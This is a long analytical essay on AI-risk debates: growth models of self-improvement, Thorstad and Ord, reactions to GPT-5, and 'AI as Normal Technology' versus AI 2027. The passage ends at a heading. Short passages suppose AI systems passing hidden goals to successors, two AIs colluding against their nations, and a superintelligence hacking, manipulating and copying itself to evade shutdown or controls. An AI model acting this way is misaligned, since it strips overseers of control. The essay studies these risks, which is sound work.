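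Much of this disagreement comes down to one number. Let A be the level of AI capability and suppose that

dA/dt = cA^p

where dA/dt is the speed at which capability grows, c is a constant, and p measures how strongly existing capability helps to produce more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats an equation of this form as the standard starting point for modelling self-improvement. Growth is slower than exponential if p is below 1 and exponential if p equals 1. If p is above 1, capability reaches infinity in finite time. Bostrom's faster model has p = 2.

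With A = 1 at the start and c = 0.5 a year, the solutions are:

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | Infinite |

The three columns are hard to tell apart after one year, so anyone estimating p from a short run of data, using a capability measure that is off by 10%, could easily mistake one case for another.

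The equation is a simplification that would stop holding once growth reached real limits. Nothing physical becomes infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects it to. He thinks a hyperbola could still describe part of the growth well, as an exponential describes the early growth of a population that later runs out of food. The value of p could also fall over time, which is roughly what Thorstad predicts when he argues that ideas get harder to find.

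Even the slowest case quadruples capability in four years. If p is 0.5, this equation produces no explosion, but a reader would still need to know what AI could do at the start and what four times that capability would allow.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A. If capability A starts at 2 and time is measured in years, A passes one million in the third year but remains finite at every later date. If A measured intelligence, this growth would look very much like the explosion that Thorstad considers improbable, even though it isn't a singularity in the mathematical sense.

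Ord argues that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If rounds took six months, then three, then one and a half, and so on, infinitely many would fit into a year. If every round took at least a month, there could be at most twelve in a year, and capability would stay finite however large each improvement was. Training and testing a new model takes time, which is a further reason to doubt a literal singularity, but a weaker reason to doubt that capability could grow dramatically within a year.

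### Models of a software-only explosion

The strongest reply to Thorstad accepts that ideas become harder to find and argues that AI could supply enough researchers to make up for it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were among those who modelled this possibility in 2025. Ord sets out a 2026 version by Davidson and colleagues, which begins with a standard economic equation for the growth of knowledge:

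dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much. The number β is above 0 and represents ideas becoming harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, L is constant and p is 1 − β. This is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential, as Thorstad would expect.

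Now suppose that AI can do the research as well as people can. The amount of labour depends on how many AI researchers the available computers can run, which is the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Replacing L with CA gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and p becomes 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, p rises from 0.5 with human researchers to 1.2 with AI researchers, although ideas become harder to find at exactly the same rate in both cases.

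Thorstad's figure for chips is, by itself, poor evidence against an explosion. The research effort needed to double hardware performance rose eighteenfold over 43 years, or about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. If the researchers were programs running on those chips, each doubling would also double the number of researchers. Each doubling would then take only about 57% as long as the last, and after a first doubling of two years, infinitely many more would fit into the next three years. The example is unrealistic, because new chips need new factories and twice as many researchers rarely do twice as much, but it shows that progress can speed up even when each doubling takes more effort.

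Software improvements don't require new factories, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that developers can use an improved system to work on the next one almost immediately. It calls the evidence that software alone could drive an explosion "preliminary", but still urges governments to prepare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews estimates of λ/β for ordinary software, the best available stand-in for AI research. A ratio above 1 means that λ is greater than β. The paper concludes that the returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

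The model has weaknesses that Thorstad could use. It assumes that research needs only labour and existing knowledge. If AI researchers also have to run experiments on a limited number of chips, a million of them may spend most of their time waiting, and extra copies will add little. The model also describes growing efficiency rather than growing intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", in which the same computers run more and more researchers, and notes that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. He regards the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, since those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Thorstad might answer that even a vast number of competent researchers would not amount to a mind thousands of times more intelligent than ours.

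Part of the dispute is about what counts as an explosion. The 2026 paper on automating AI research defines it as an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. An acceleration that happened and then stopped would meet that definition but not Thorstad's. According to Ord in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Davidson thinks the most likely outcome is about five years of AI progress in one calendar year, followed by a plateau. Ord calls the five-year figure guesswork. If Davidson is right, Thorstad could still be correct about the singularity, even though people would live through the fastest technological change in their history.

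### Thorstad's policy conclusions

Thorstad argues that doubt about a singularity weakens the case for paying now to have one's brain preserved. Some people hope a singularity will let them upload their minds to computers, and may consider having their brains preserved until then. The longer they have to wait, the more likely it is that the preservation will fail or the company will go bankrupt. Thorstad also thinks windfall clauses, under which AI companies would promise to share extreme profits, become less urgent, though they remain important.

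For fearful believers, his target is an argument by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, a superintelligence emerges so quickly that it gains power over the whole world before anyone can respond, and then pursues goals that conflict with human survival. Without a singularity, this argument loses its account of how one system gets so far ahead. Thorstad approves of attempts to argue for existential risk without one, but thinks they face three difficulties:

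- slower progress gives rival projects time to compete, and gives society time to react;
- less powerful systems may be unable to cause an existential catastrophe, which even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not do;
- if the danger is further away, today's safety work may not fit tomorrow's systems, and later generations may be better placed to act.

The first two follow fairly directly from slower growth. The third needs another premise, because slow growth after human-level AI doesn't mean human-level AI is far away. If it arrived in three years and then improved at an ordinary pace, preparing for it would be urgent even without an explosion. Thorstad does apply the point only "insofar as" an argument is about more distant threats.

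ExpertFile's publicity notice *Arguments against the singularity* (2024) drops such conditions and presents Thorstad's paper as showing that arguments for AI surpassing human intelligence give no "reasonable cause for worry". Thorstad argued against machines becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and granted for the sake of argument that they might come close to human intelligence. The notice also offers him as a commentator on deepfakes, misinformation and election interference, so it can't mean that AI as a whole is safe.

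Other sceptics have also turned from the singularity to nearer problems. An essay in Communications of the ACM, written soon after a program beat the world champion at Go, put the chance of a singularity in the foreseeable future at "exceedingly small". It then warned that automation could eliminate up to half the jobs in some Western economies within decades. The essay therefore dismissed the singularity while also rejecting the low-present-risk claim, at least for jobs.

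Thorstad would rather people concentrated on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism, as he explained in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety. His paper supports those priorities to some extent, because it gives reason to think one route to catastrophe is less likely. Whether they are right also depends on how likely the other routes are and what money could achieve against each problem.

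### Ord's four dangers without an explosion

The philosopher Toby Ord also doubts that self-improvement will cause an intelligence explosion, but draws a very different conclusion. When Rob Wiblin asked him on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2026 whether it would, Ord answered "No", then explained that he considered it unlikely but credible. He argued that AI research involves much more than programming. It also requires deciding which problems matter and inventing new designs, and he saw little evidence that AI could yet do either. He thought progress might level off even if AI could replace every human researcher.

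He nevertheless thinks self-improvement could be dangerous in four ways.

**Safety work may fall behind.** AI might speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment and governance. Suppose it made capabilities work five times as fast and safety work twice as fast. After a year, developers would have systems that would otherwise have taken five years to build, but only two years' worth of safety work.

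**One misaligned system could corrupt its successors.** If an AI with goals of its own helps to build the next model, it has a reason to pass those goals on, and the next model could do the same. Ord treats this risk as independent of speed. It could arise in a project that moved no faster than human researchers do now, if the project left enough of the work to AI and checked too little of it.

**Society could lose the chance to learn from smaller accidents.** People had muskets before machine guns and slow cars before fast ones, so they could make rules in response to limited harm. If AI research ran five times faster, the model released in 2027 might be the one that would otherwise have appeared in 2032, and the public would never get the weaker models whose accidents would have served as warnings.

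**The leading developer could get much further ahead.** Today a company that is a year behind the leader stays about a year behind. If the leader makes five years' worth of progress in one year while its rival makes one, the gap grows to five years. The prospect of such a lead would encourage companies to race, and the lead itself could concentrate power in the winner. But Davidson guesses that progress would then plateau, so a rival that went through the same acceleration a year later might catch up. The effect of the lead would depend on how the leader used it in the meantime.

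Three of these dangers require AI progress to speed up, but none requires runaway progress. The dangers are reasons not to set P(H|A, not E) close to zero in the earlier formula for P(H), while the difficulties Thorstad raises are reasons to keep it low. Neither Thorstad nor Ord gives a number for it. Ord's examples show how harm could occur, but they don't show that it would be permanent or kill everyone.

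Ord thinks the absence of an explosion makes a difference. In Yudkowsky's older picture, a program rewrites itself a thousand times in a day, and its makers have to get everything right before they start it. Ord considers the present process somewhat safer, because people work alongside the AI, can see what is going wrong and have tools for looking inside a model.

### Karpathy's forecast of ordinary growth

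Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, expects something even less dramatic. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put AGI about a decade away and predicted that it would blend into the roughly 2% annual economic growth of the past 250 years. He had looked for a jump in the growth figures from the computer and the smartphone and found none, because each had spread gradually. He saw AI as a continuation of the same automation.

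Patel objected that AGI would replace workers instead of giving them better tools, and that growth did speed up in the Industrial Revolution. The historical pattern Karpathy cites is good evidence about technologies that still needed people to run them, but weaker evidence about AGI, which might not need them.

He expected AGI within about ten years but rejected explosive growth. In the same interview, he thought people would probably lose understanding and control of their systems little by little as they handed more work to competing AIs. That could happen even if the economy grew at 2% a year, a rate that doubles it in 35 years.

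### Which arguments about risk become weaker

Without an intelligence explosion, the argument that a single system could suddenly become dominant weakens most. An AI slightly ahead of its rivals would still have to deal with them, and with governments that have had time to notice it. The argument that humanity has only one chance to get alignment right also weakens, since developers could find faults in one model and correct them in the next. There is also less reason to fear that the first company to reach human-level AI will rule the world a few months later.

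A developer could still become dominant more slowly, by owning most of the chips or buying its competitors. The accumulating harms that Kasirzadeh describes don't depend on an explosion, and neither does the use of AI by criminals or repressive governments. Early warnings help only if people act on them, and slower growth gives people more time to act.

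## The reaction to GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, and many users and journalists found it disappointing. In their reactions to this one product, officials and commentators in Washington were less careful than Thorstad to separate the three claims. Thorstad had argued against an intelligence explosion without claiming that advanced AI was far away or that today's AI was safe.

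Two days later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, declared on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces his post. As Sacks described these narratives, the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". He made three observations against them:

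- the leading models clustered around similar benchmark scores;
- companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible if one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff;
- models were specialising in areas such as coding and mathematics, instead of one model becoming best at everything.

Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* highlighted Sacks' caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". He was glad that five American companies were competing at the frontier, and wanted more of them to release open-source models. He thought the most likely bad outcome was an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship and control. He also called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". His post proposed no changes to safety rules or export controls.

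Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". His policy conclusion became clearer in September. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025), he wanted the world to run on American chips and models and measured success in the AI race by market share, as he also told Axios in *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). That policy doesn't require AGI to be far away, since someone who expected AGI in three years might also want other countries to depend on American technology.

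The economist Tyler Cowen supported Sacks on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, "whether destructive or utopian".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, replied that Washington was misreading a botched launch. The name had led people to expect a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released several better models in between, and it had designed GPT-5 partly to be cheap to run. He quoted a Financial Times report that Washington had turned to spreading American chips and models "with AGI no longer considered a risk", but pointed out that the administration had adopted this priority months before GPT-5. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* noted that President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China shortly after Sacks's post. The timing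 doesn't show that disappointment with GPT-5 caused the decision, and Mowshowitz's chronology suggests officials had found a new argument for an existing policy.

### Clustering and an intelligence explosion

In the growth models described earlier, progress becomes explosive only once AI does most of the research. Nobody had automated AI research by August 2025, so those models also predicted that competing companies would stay close together at that stage.

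Let E be an intelligence explosion within the next 20 years and K the clustering that Sacks observed. Then:

P(E|K) = P(E) P(K|E) / [P(E) P(K|E) + P(not E) P(K|not E)]

Suppose someone gives an explosion a 20% chance and thinks clustering in 2025 has a 90% chance if no explosion is coming. If an explosion would start only after AI research is automated, clustering beforehand might still have an 80% chance, and seeing it lowers the estimate from 20% to about 18%. If an explosion should have been under way by 2025, clustering might have only a 10% chance, and seeing it lowers the estimate to about 3%. Sacks had strong evidence against a takeoff already in progress but weak evidence against a later one. Cowen was right that GPT-5 counted against the extreme scenarios, but only slightly against most of them.

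Published scores could also stay close together in the early months of an intelligence explosion. According to Obsolete, a company that automated AI research would have a powerful incentive to keep this secret and use the system for its own work. Specialisation is also weak evidence against an explosion, because a system could speed up AI research by being very good at programming and experiments while remaining ordinary at everything else.

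Sacks was right on the important point that close competition is a reason to think a single dominant AI is less likely. Scenarios with one had been prominent for years, above all in the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Faster research could still widen a small gap, as Ord warned, but a leader three months ahead has much less time to exploit its advantage than one two years ahead.

Sacks also quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power among many combinations of people and AI. That balance would make it harder for one system to take over, but it would do less to prevent the gradual loss of control that Karpathy described.

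### GPT-5 as evidence about timelines

The absence of an intelligence explosion is weak evidence that transformative AI is far away. Karpathy, for example, forecasts AGI without one. GPT-5 could still have been direct evidence that transformative AI is not coming soon if it had shown that progress was slowing.

One way to check is METR's time horizon. This is the length of programming task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Obsolete gives the figures for three generations, and the last column is calculated from them.

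| Model | Months since the previous model in the table | Time horizon | Increase | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | | 9 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | 34 | 5 minutes | 33-fold | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27-fold | 6.1 |

Obsolete said the smaller increase suggested a relative slowdown, but noted that GPT-5 had arrived after a shorter interval. There was no slowdown once that interval is taken into account, because the horizon doubled slightly faster between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than before.

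Some benchmarks showed a smaller gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On the MMLU knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. But the maximum score is 100%, so GPT-5 could have gained at most 14 points.

A sceptic could object that all these tests overstate how useful the models are. Obsolete mentions a METR experiment suggesting that AI tools can slow programmers down while making them think they are working faster. This objection is a better argument for the not-soon claim than GPT-5's launch, because it gives a reason why rising scores might not change the economy.

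Krishnan did not say how soon he meant by "imminent". GPT-5 was good evidence for his claim if he meant within a few months, but very weak evidence if he meant within ten years. If someone gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the next decade, spread evenly over the ten years, then after one year without it they would put the chance for the remaining nine years at about 47%.

### The models already in use

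Neither the clustering nor GPT-5's modest gains were evidence that existing models were safe. Sacks did write that AI was "still at zero" in setting its own objectives, and that people had to prompt it heavily and check its output. If so, the models of 2025 were unlikely to escape human control on their own, but criminals could still misuse them by supplying the objective.

One of Sacks's reasons for optimism could increase the present risk. He welcomed open-source models because they provided 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. Obsolete warned that users can easily remove the safety features from these models. OpenAI had just released its first such model since GPT-2, and had tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The company concluded that the model might marginally increase such abilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. That result is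 reassuring about one model, but it required a specific test and could not have been inferred from a ranking of the leading companies.

### Gradual progress and opportunities to intervene

If no system suddenly leaps ahead, people will have time to notice a danger and stop it. Sacks's picture of steady competition suggests this further argument for optimism, which Swoboda and colleagues call the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a short version, saying that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked whether people wouldn't notice that an AI was trying to exterminate them, and then turn off the computers.

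Swoboda and colleagues list five checkpoints:

- deciding whether to build a superintelligence;
- giving up control of the resources it needs;
- developing a fully automated economy;
- giving it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- shutting it down if it becomes a threat.

Five chances to stop the danger are much safer than one if they are independent, but may be no safer if the same cause makes people fail every time. If people had a 50% chance of success at each of five independent checkpoints, the chance of failing at all five would be about 3%. If commercial pressure prevented them from acting at the first checkpoint and continued to do so at the others, the chance of failing at all five could be as high as 50%.

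Swoboda and colleagues have little faith in the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists, because it could hack into weapons systems, manipulate people and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to shut it down. This argument is convincing for a system far beyond human ability, but less so for one slightly beyond it, which gradual progress would produce first and which might still depend on people for electricity and chips.

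They consider the decision whether to build such a system more promising, provided that people can recognise the danger and cooperate to avoid it. In practice, the argument works under these conditions:

- dangerous abilities show up in tests or limited accidents before they can cause irreversible harm;
- enough people agree about what the evidence means while there is still time to act;
- every company and government able to build the system stops, or somebody can make them stop.

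Gradual progress helps with the first condition, but not reliably, since new abilities have sometimes surprised a model's own developers. Competition makes the last condition harder to meet, because a company that stops alone may fall behind the other four. No leading developer joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. Competition doesn't rule out every pause, though. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, as Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026), but only after its models had hacked another company.

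### Marcus and LeCun

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, saw GPT-5 as confirmation that making models bigger would not lead to AGI. In the New York Times, he called the chances of AGI by 2027 remote. Asked on X about a range of 4 to 15 years, he said that 8 to 15 was closer to his view. Counted from 2025, that means 2033 to 2040, so his forecast does not clearly support the claim that AGI is more than ten years away.

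Despite his doubts, he also worried about existing systems, partly because they were unreliable. In May 2023 he had told a US Senate subcommittee that chatbots could spread convincing falsehoods on a huge scale, and had asked for a safety review, like the one for new medicines, before companies released chatbots widely.

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, is at least as doubtful about language models. He said in 2022 that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 answered a question about this correctly the following year. That mistake doesn't refute his wider view. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still did not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence.

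LeCun draws a different conclusion about risk. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign, he told a worried senator that people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence were deceiving him. LeCun and Marcus agree that language models alone will not produce AGI but disagree about whether these models already need strict oversight, so quoting either of them on AGI does not settle how risky current AI is.

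### Progress since GPT-5

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5, or around 10 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, a rise of nearly 16 points a year since GPT-5, so progress clearly did not stall. Epoch put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, which suggests fast and fairly steady progress rather than runaway acceleration.

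The time horizons METR measured also grew. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026 with a revised set of tasks, put GPT-5 at 3 hours 34 minutes. METR later put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and it has corrected some recent values downward by up to 20%.

The leading companies also stayed close together, as Sacks had observed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. In the same post, he wrote that superhuman AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. A small gap between the companies is weak evidence of how soon transformative AI will arrive, because they can all advance quickly while staying level.

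### The administration's arguments in 2026

In 2026, Sacks relied less on the limits of AI and more on the dangers of regulation. At Davos in January, he called pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" and warned that 1,200 state laws could make the United States lose the AI race with China (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). In August, he argued that a federal regulator would create queues of models awaiting approval. Kahn reports that he called this a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. He accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Amodei replied that many of the rules his company supported exempted smaller developers.

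Sacks also wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". He had raised the same fear of concentrated power in his 2025 post, but this argument doesn't depend on AI being weak or AGI being far off. Evidence of faster progress would not refute it and might strengthen it.

Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also questioned motives, suggesting that researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off new calls for regulation, was "orchestrated". Even if it was, Coxon's warnings could still be correct. Sacks's own interests also invite scrutiny. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, his venture firm holds stakes in many AI startups, and some officials privately looked into whether he could profit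 from blocking regulation.

By then Sacks had left his post as adviser to co-chair a White House technology council, and Krishnan had left the White House at the end of June. But Sacks still had influence. In May he persuaded Trump to scrap a planned executive order on reviewing AI models. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn* describes a voluntary plan under which companies would let the government examine new models before public release. Anthropic's Mythos, which could find weaknesses in computer systems, had alarmed officials.

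Trump later signed a slimmed-down order at the urging of his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In September he called warnings about unregulated AI a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail it needed was a "strong and smart" president, as The Daily Beast reported in *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*. But two weeks later he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies. Bessent worried mainly that AI-led cyberattacks could cause havoc in the banking system. He had reason to want the review whether or not AGI was imminent, because existing models could already find the weaknesses such attacks exploit.

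## AI as Normal Technology and AI 2027

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet and predicts that AI will change the economy over decades. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, and disappointment with GPT-5 later brought it new readers. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor told those readers in their newsletter of the same name that anyone persuaded by one weak release had probably misunderstood the argument. They expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep growing fast, so they don't think a breakthrough should change anyone's mind either.

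Two weeks before the essay, the AI Futures Project, a Californian research group directed by AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called AI 2027. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), AI agents in the scenario become better than people at virtually every task within two years, and the United States and China enter an arms race. In the worst ending, each country relies on AI to defend it against the other, but the two AIs make a deal with each other. In another, humanity muddles through, partly thanks to a mediocre system for controlling AI.

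Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat AI. The AI Futures Project's case has the same three parts. In both, the description could be right or the advice good even if the prediction is wrong.

### How fast people are adopting AI

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, adoption and diffusion. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, as organisations, habits and laws adjust. AI methods can be invented quickly even when the later stages are slow.

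"AI as Normal Technology" draws part of its evidence from about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals by predicting, for example, who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these use statistical techniques that are decades old, because newer models are harder to check. A tool for predicting sepsis from the health-software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to base its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

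A technology can spread slowly even where mistakes do little harm. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity had little effect on productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines.

The AI Futures Project replied in July 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander, who had also worked on AI 2027, and his colleagues. They objected that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. They cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Most of these people had started using AI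 without waiting for their institutions to decide whether to adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such figures mix serious uses with trivial ones. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 76% and the 12% come from different surveys, and much of the gap is probably due to differences in what they counted. Neither figure is a good guide to adoption in late 2026.

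### The predicted limits on AI

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and will not far surpass people. They argue that progress will be slow because AI often has to learn from the real world. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because each round of improvement required more driving on real roads, which developers could not safely rush.

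"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argues that power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. People have gained power through tools, so the paper compares AI with people who use AI. It considers the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

To make this claim testable, "AI as Normal Technology" picks two tasks: forecasting events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. It predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better at either than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, because much of the remaining error is irreducible. An election, for example, depends partly on chance. The prediction about persuasion is narrow. An AI getting more people to give to charity would not refute it, because people often give willingly.

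Alexander and his colleagues agree that some error is irreducible, but see no reason why the limit should be at the present human level. In 1980 professional pundits might have seemed the best forecasters, but superforecasters later did better, and teams of superforecasters did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was their own point, since human ability rises with better data and tools, including AI. Their reply makes the prediction harder to test, because if the human team can use any AI, AI alone will win only where people add nothing, as in chess. The original wording, which allows the team only simple tools, is a fairer test.

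Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is a version of the not-soon claim, not the no-singularity claim. They reject a fast takeoff but decline to predict what comes after the world they describe. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could not have foreseen electricity or computers. They also think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines automated most physical ones, which would probably make it transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

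"AI as Normal Technology" does not claim that current AI risk is low. It argues that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power become more important than catastrophe, because people will use AI to pursue their own interests. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, points out that the paper's argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

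### Resilience as policy

Resilience means acting in advance so that society can limit the damage when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the policies that promote it into four groups:

- protecting a free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy;
- building knowledge and capacity through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government;
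- early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and defences against known risks;
- promoting competition, releasing open models and dividing oversight among several regulators.

*AI as Normal Technology* opposes "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences for building it or bans on open models. It argues that these policies are hard to enforce because the necessary knowledge is already widespread. It also warns that if everyone depends on a few models, one flaw will expose everyone, as when computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

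For similar reasons, "AI as Normal Technology" argues that the main defences should be outside the model. A model can't determine from a request for a persuasive email whether the user is planning an advertising campaign or a fraud. Spam filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the email.

### If Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is wrong

Most of what "AI as Normal Technology" recommends, including incident reports and expert officials, would still be useful to a government facing a superintelligence. For that reason, Narayanan and Kapoor call everything in the first three groups "no regret" policies.

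Narayanan and Kapoor concede that competition and open models might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. A government can merge its regulators if things go badly, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The case for open release therefore assumes that clear warnings will come before anyone releases a model that is too dangerous. To improve the chances of getting such warnings in time, Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early-warning system.

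"AI as Normal Technology" favors controlling AI over aligning it, and this position depends more heavily on the prediction. It recommends that companies audit and monitor AI, give it as little access as possible and build in ways to stop it. Alexander and his colleagues think these controls will work while AI is close to human ability, but fail once it is well beyond that. They compare advanced AI to a hostile intelligence service. The CIA has good computer security, but it still has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies.

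Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to notice dangerous behaviour early, because a system that took orders too literally would fail at minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones. Alexander and his colleagues replied with the example of the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X in July 2025 after what they described as an untested update. It was soon back in use. The incident is good evidence that companies sometimes release products carelessly, but weaker evidence that they would give an AI control of something critical, since Grok had no such control.

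The two sides also disagree about how to treat uncertain risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. An asteroid with a 2% chance of hitting Earth is a speculative risk, because further measurements will show whether it is on course. Alexander and his colleagues doubt that the category is coherent, and they object to giving such risks less priority. They argue that someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be zero or 10% should treat it as 5% until more evidence arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such estimates too poorly grounded to guide policy, though they do not recommend ignoring the risk.

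### AI 2027 and its main premise

The AI Futures Project describes AI as perhaps the fastest-spreading technology ever. Its main prediction is that in 2 to 10 years (counting from 2025), AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, and that the models it produces will make the limits in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay irrelevant. The argument needs three things to be true:

- AI can take over the work of AI research;
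- automated research produces a large jump in ability, not a modest one;
- the resulting AI can overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as regulation and the lack of robots.

Slow diffusion is a weak objection to the first, because an AI company can use its own models without persuading a hospital board, retraining a profession or getting a regulator's approval. The growth models discussed earlier show that the second is possible but far from certain.

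Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the singularity claim. They argue that better technical design can't remove external bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to run a drug trial or learn how a particular company works. Alexander and his colleagues answer that these delays depend on how much an AI learns from each experience. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so an AI need not take two decades. One of their readers objected that people learning to ride bicycles and motorcycles seem to rely on abilities they already have, which a machine might have to acquire from scratch. The teenage driver shows that fast learning is possible, but not that AI will achieve it.

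Self-improvement matters less to Narayanan and Kapoor's case than to their opponents', because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if it can improve itself. But they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Alexander and his colleagues argue that much of what they recommend would still apply without the self-improvement loop. If transformative AI is 50 years away, it will be a problem for today's children, and people already regret that earlier generations did not deal with climate change or antibiotic resistance sooner. If superintelligence is impossible, AI could still match the most brilliant people, work many times faster and exist in any number of copies. These are good reasons for research and transparency, but weaker reasons for treating the next decade as the deadline or believing that humanity will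 get only one chance, because both views depend on a sudden leap.

### The statement of common ground

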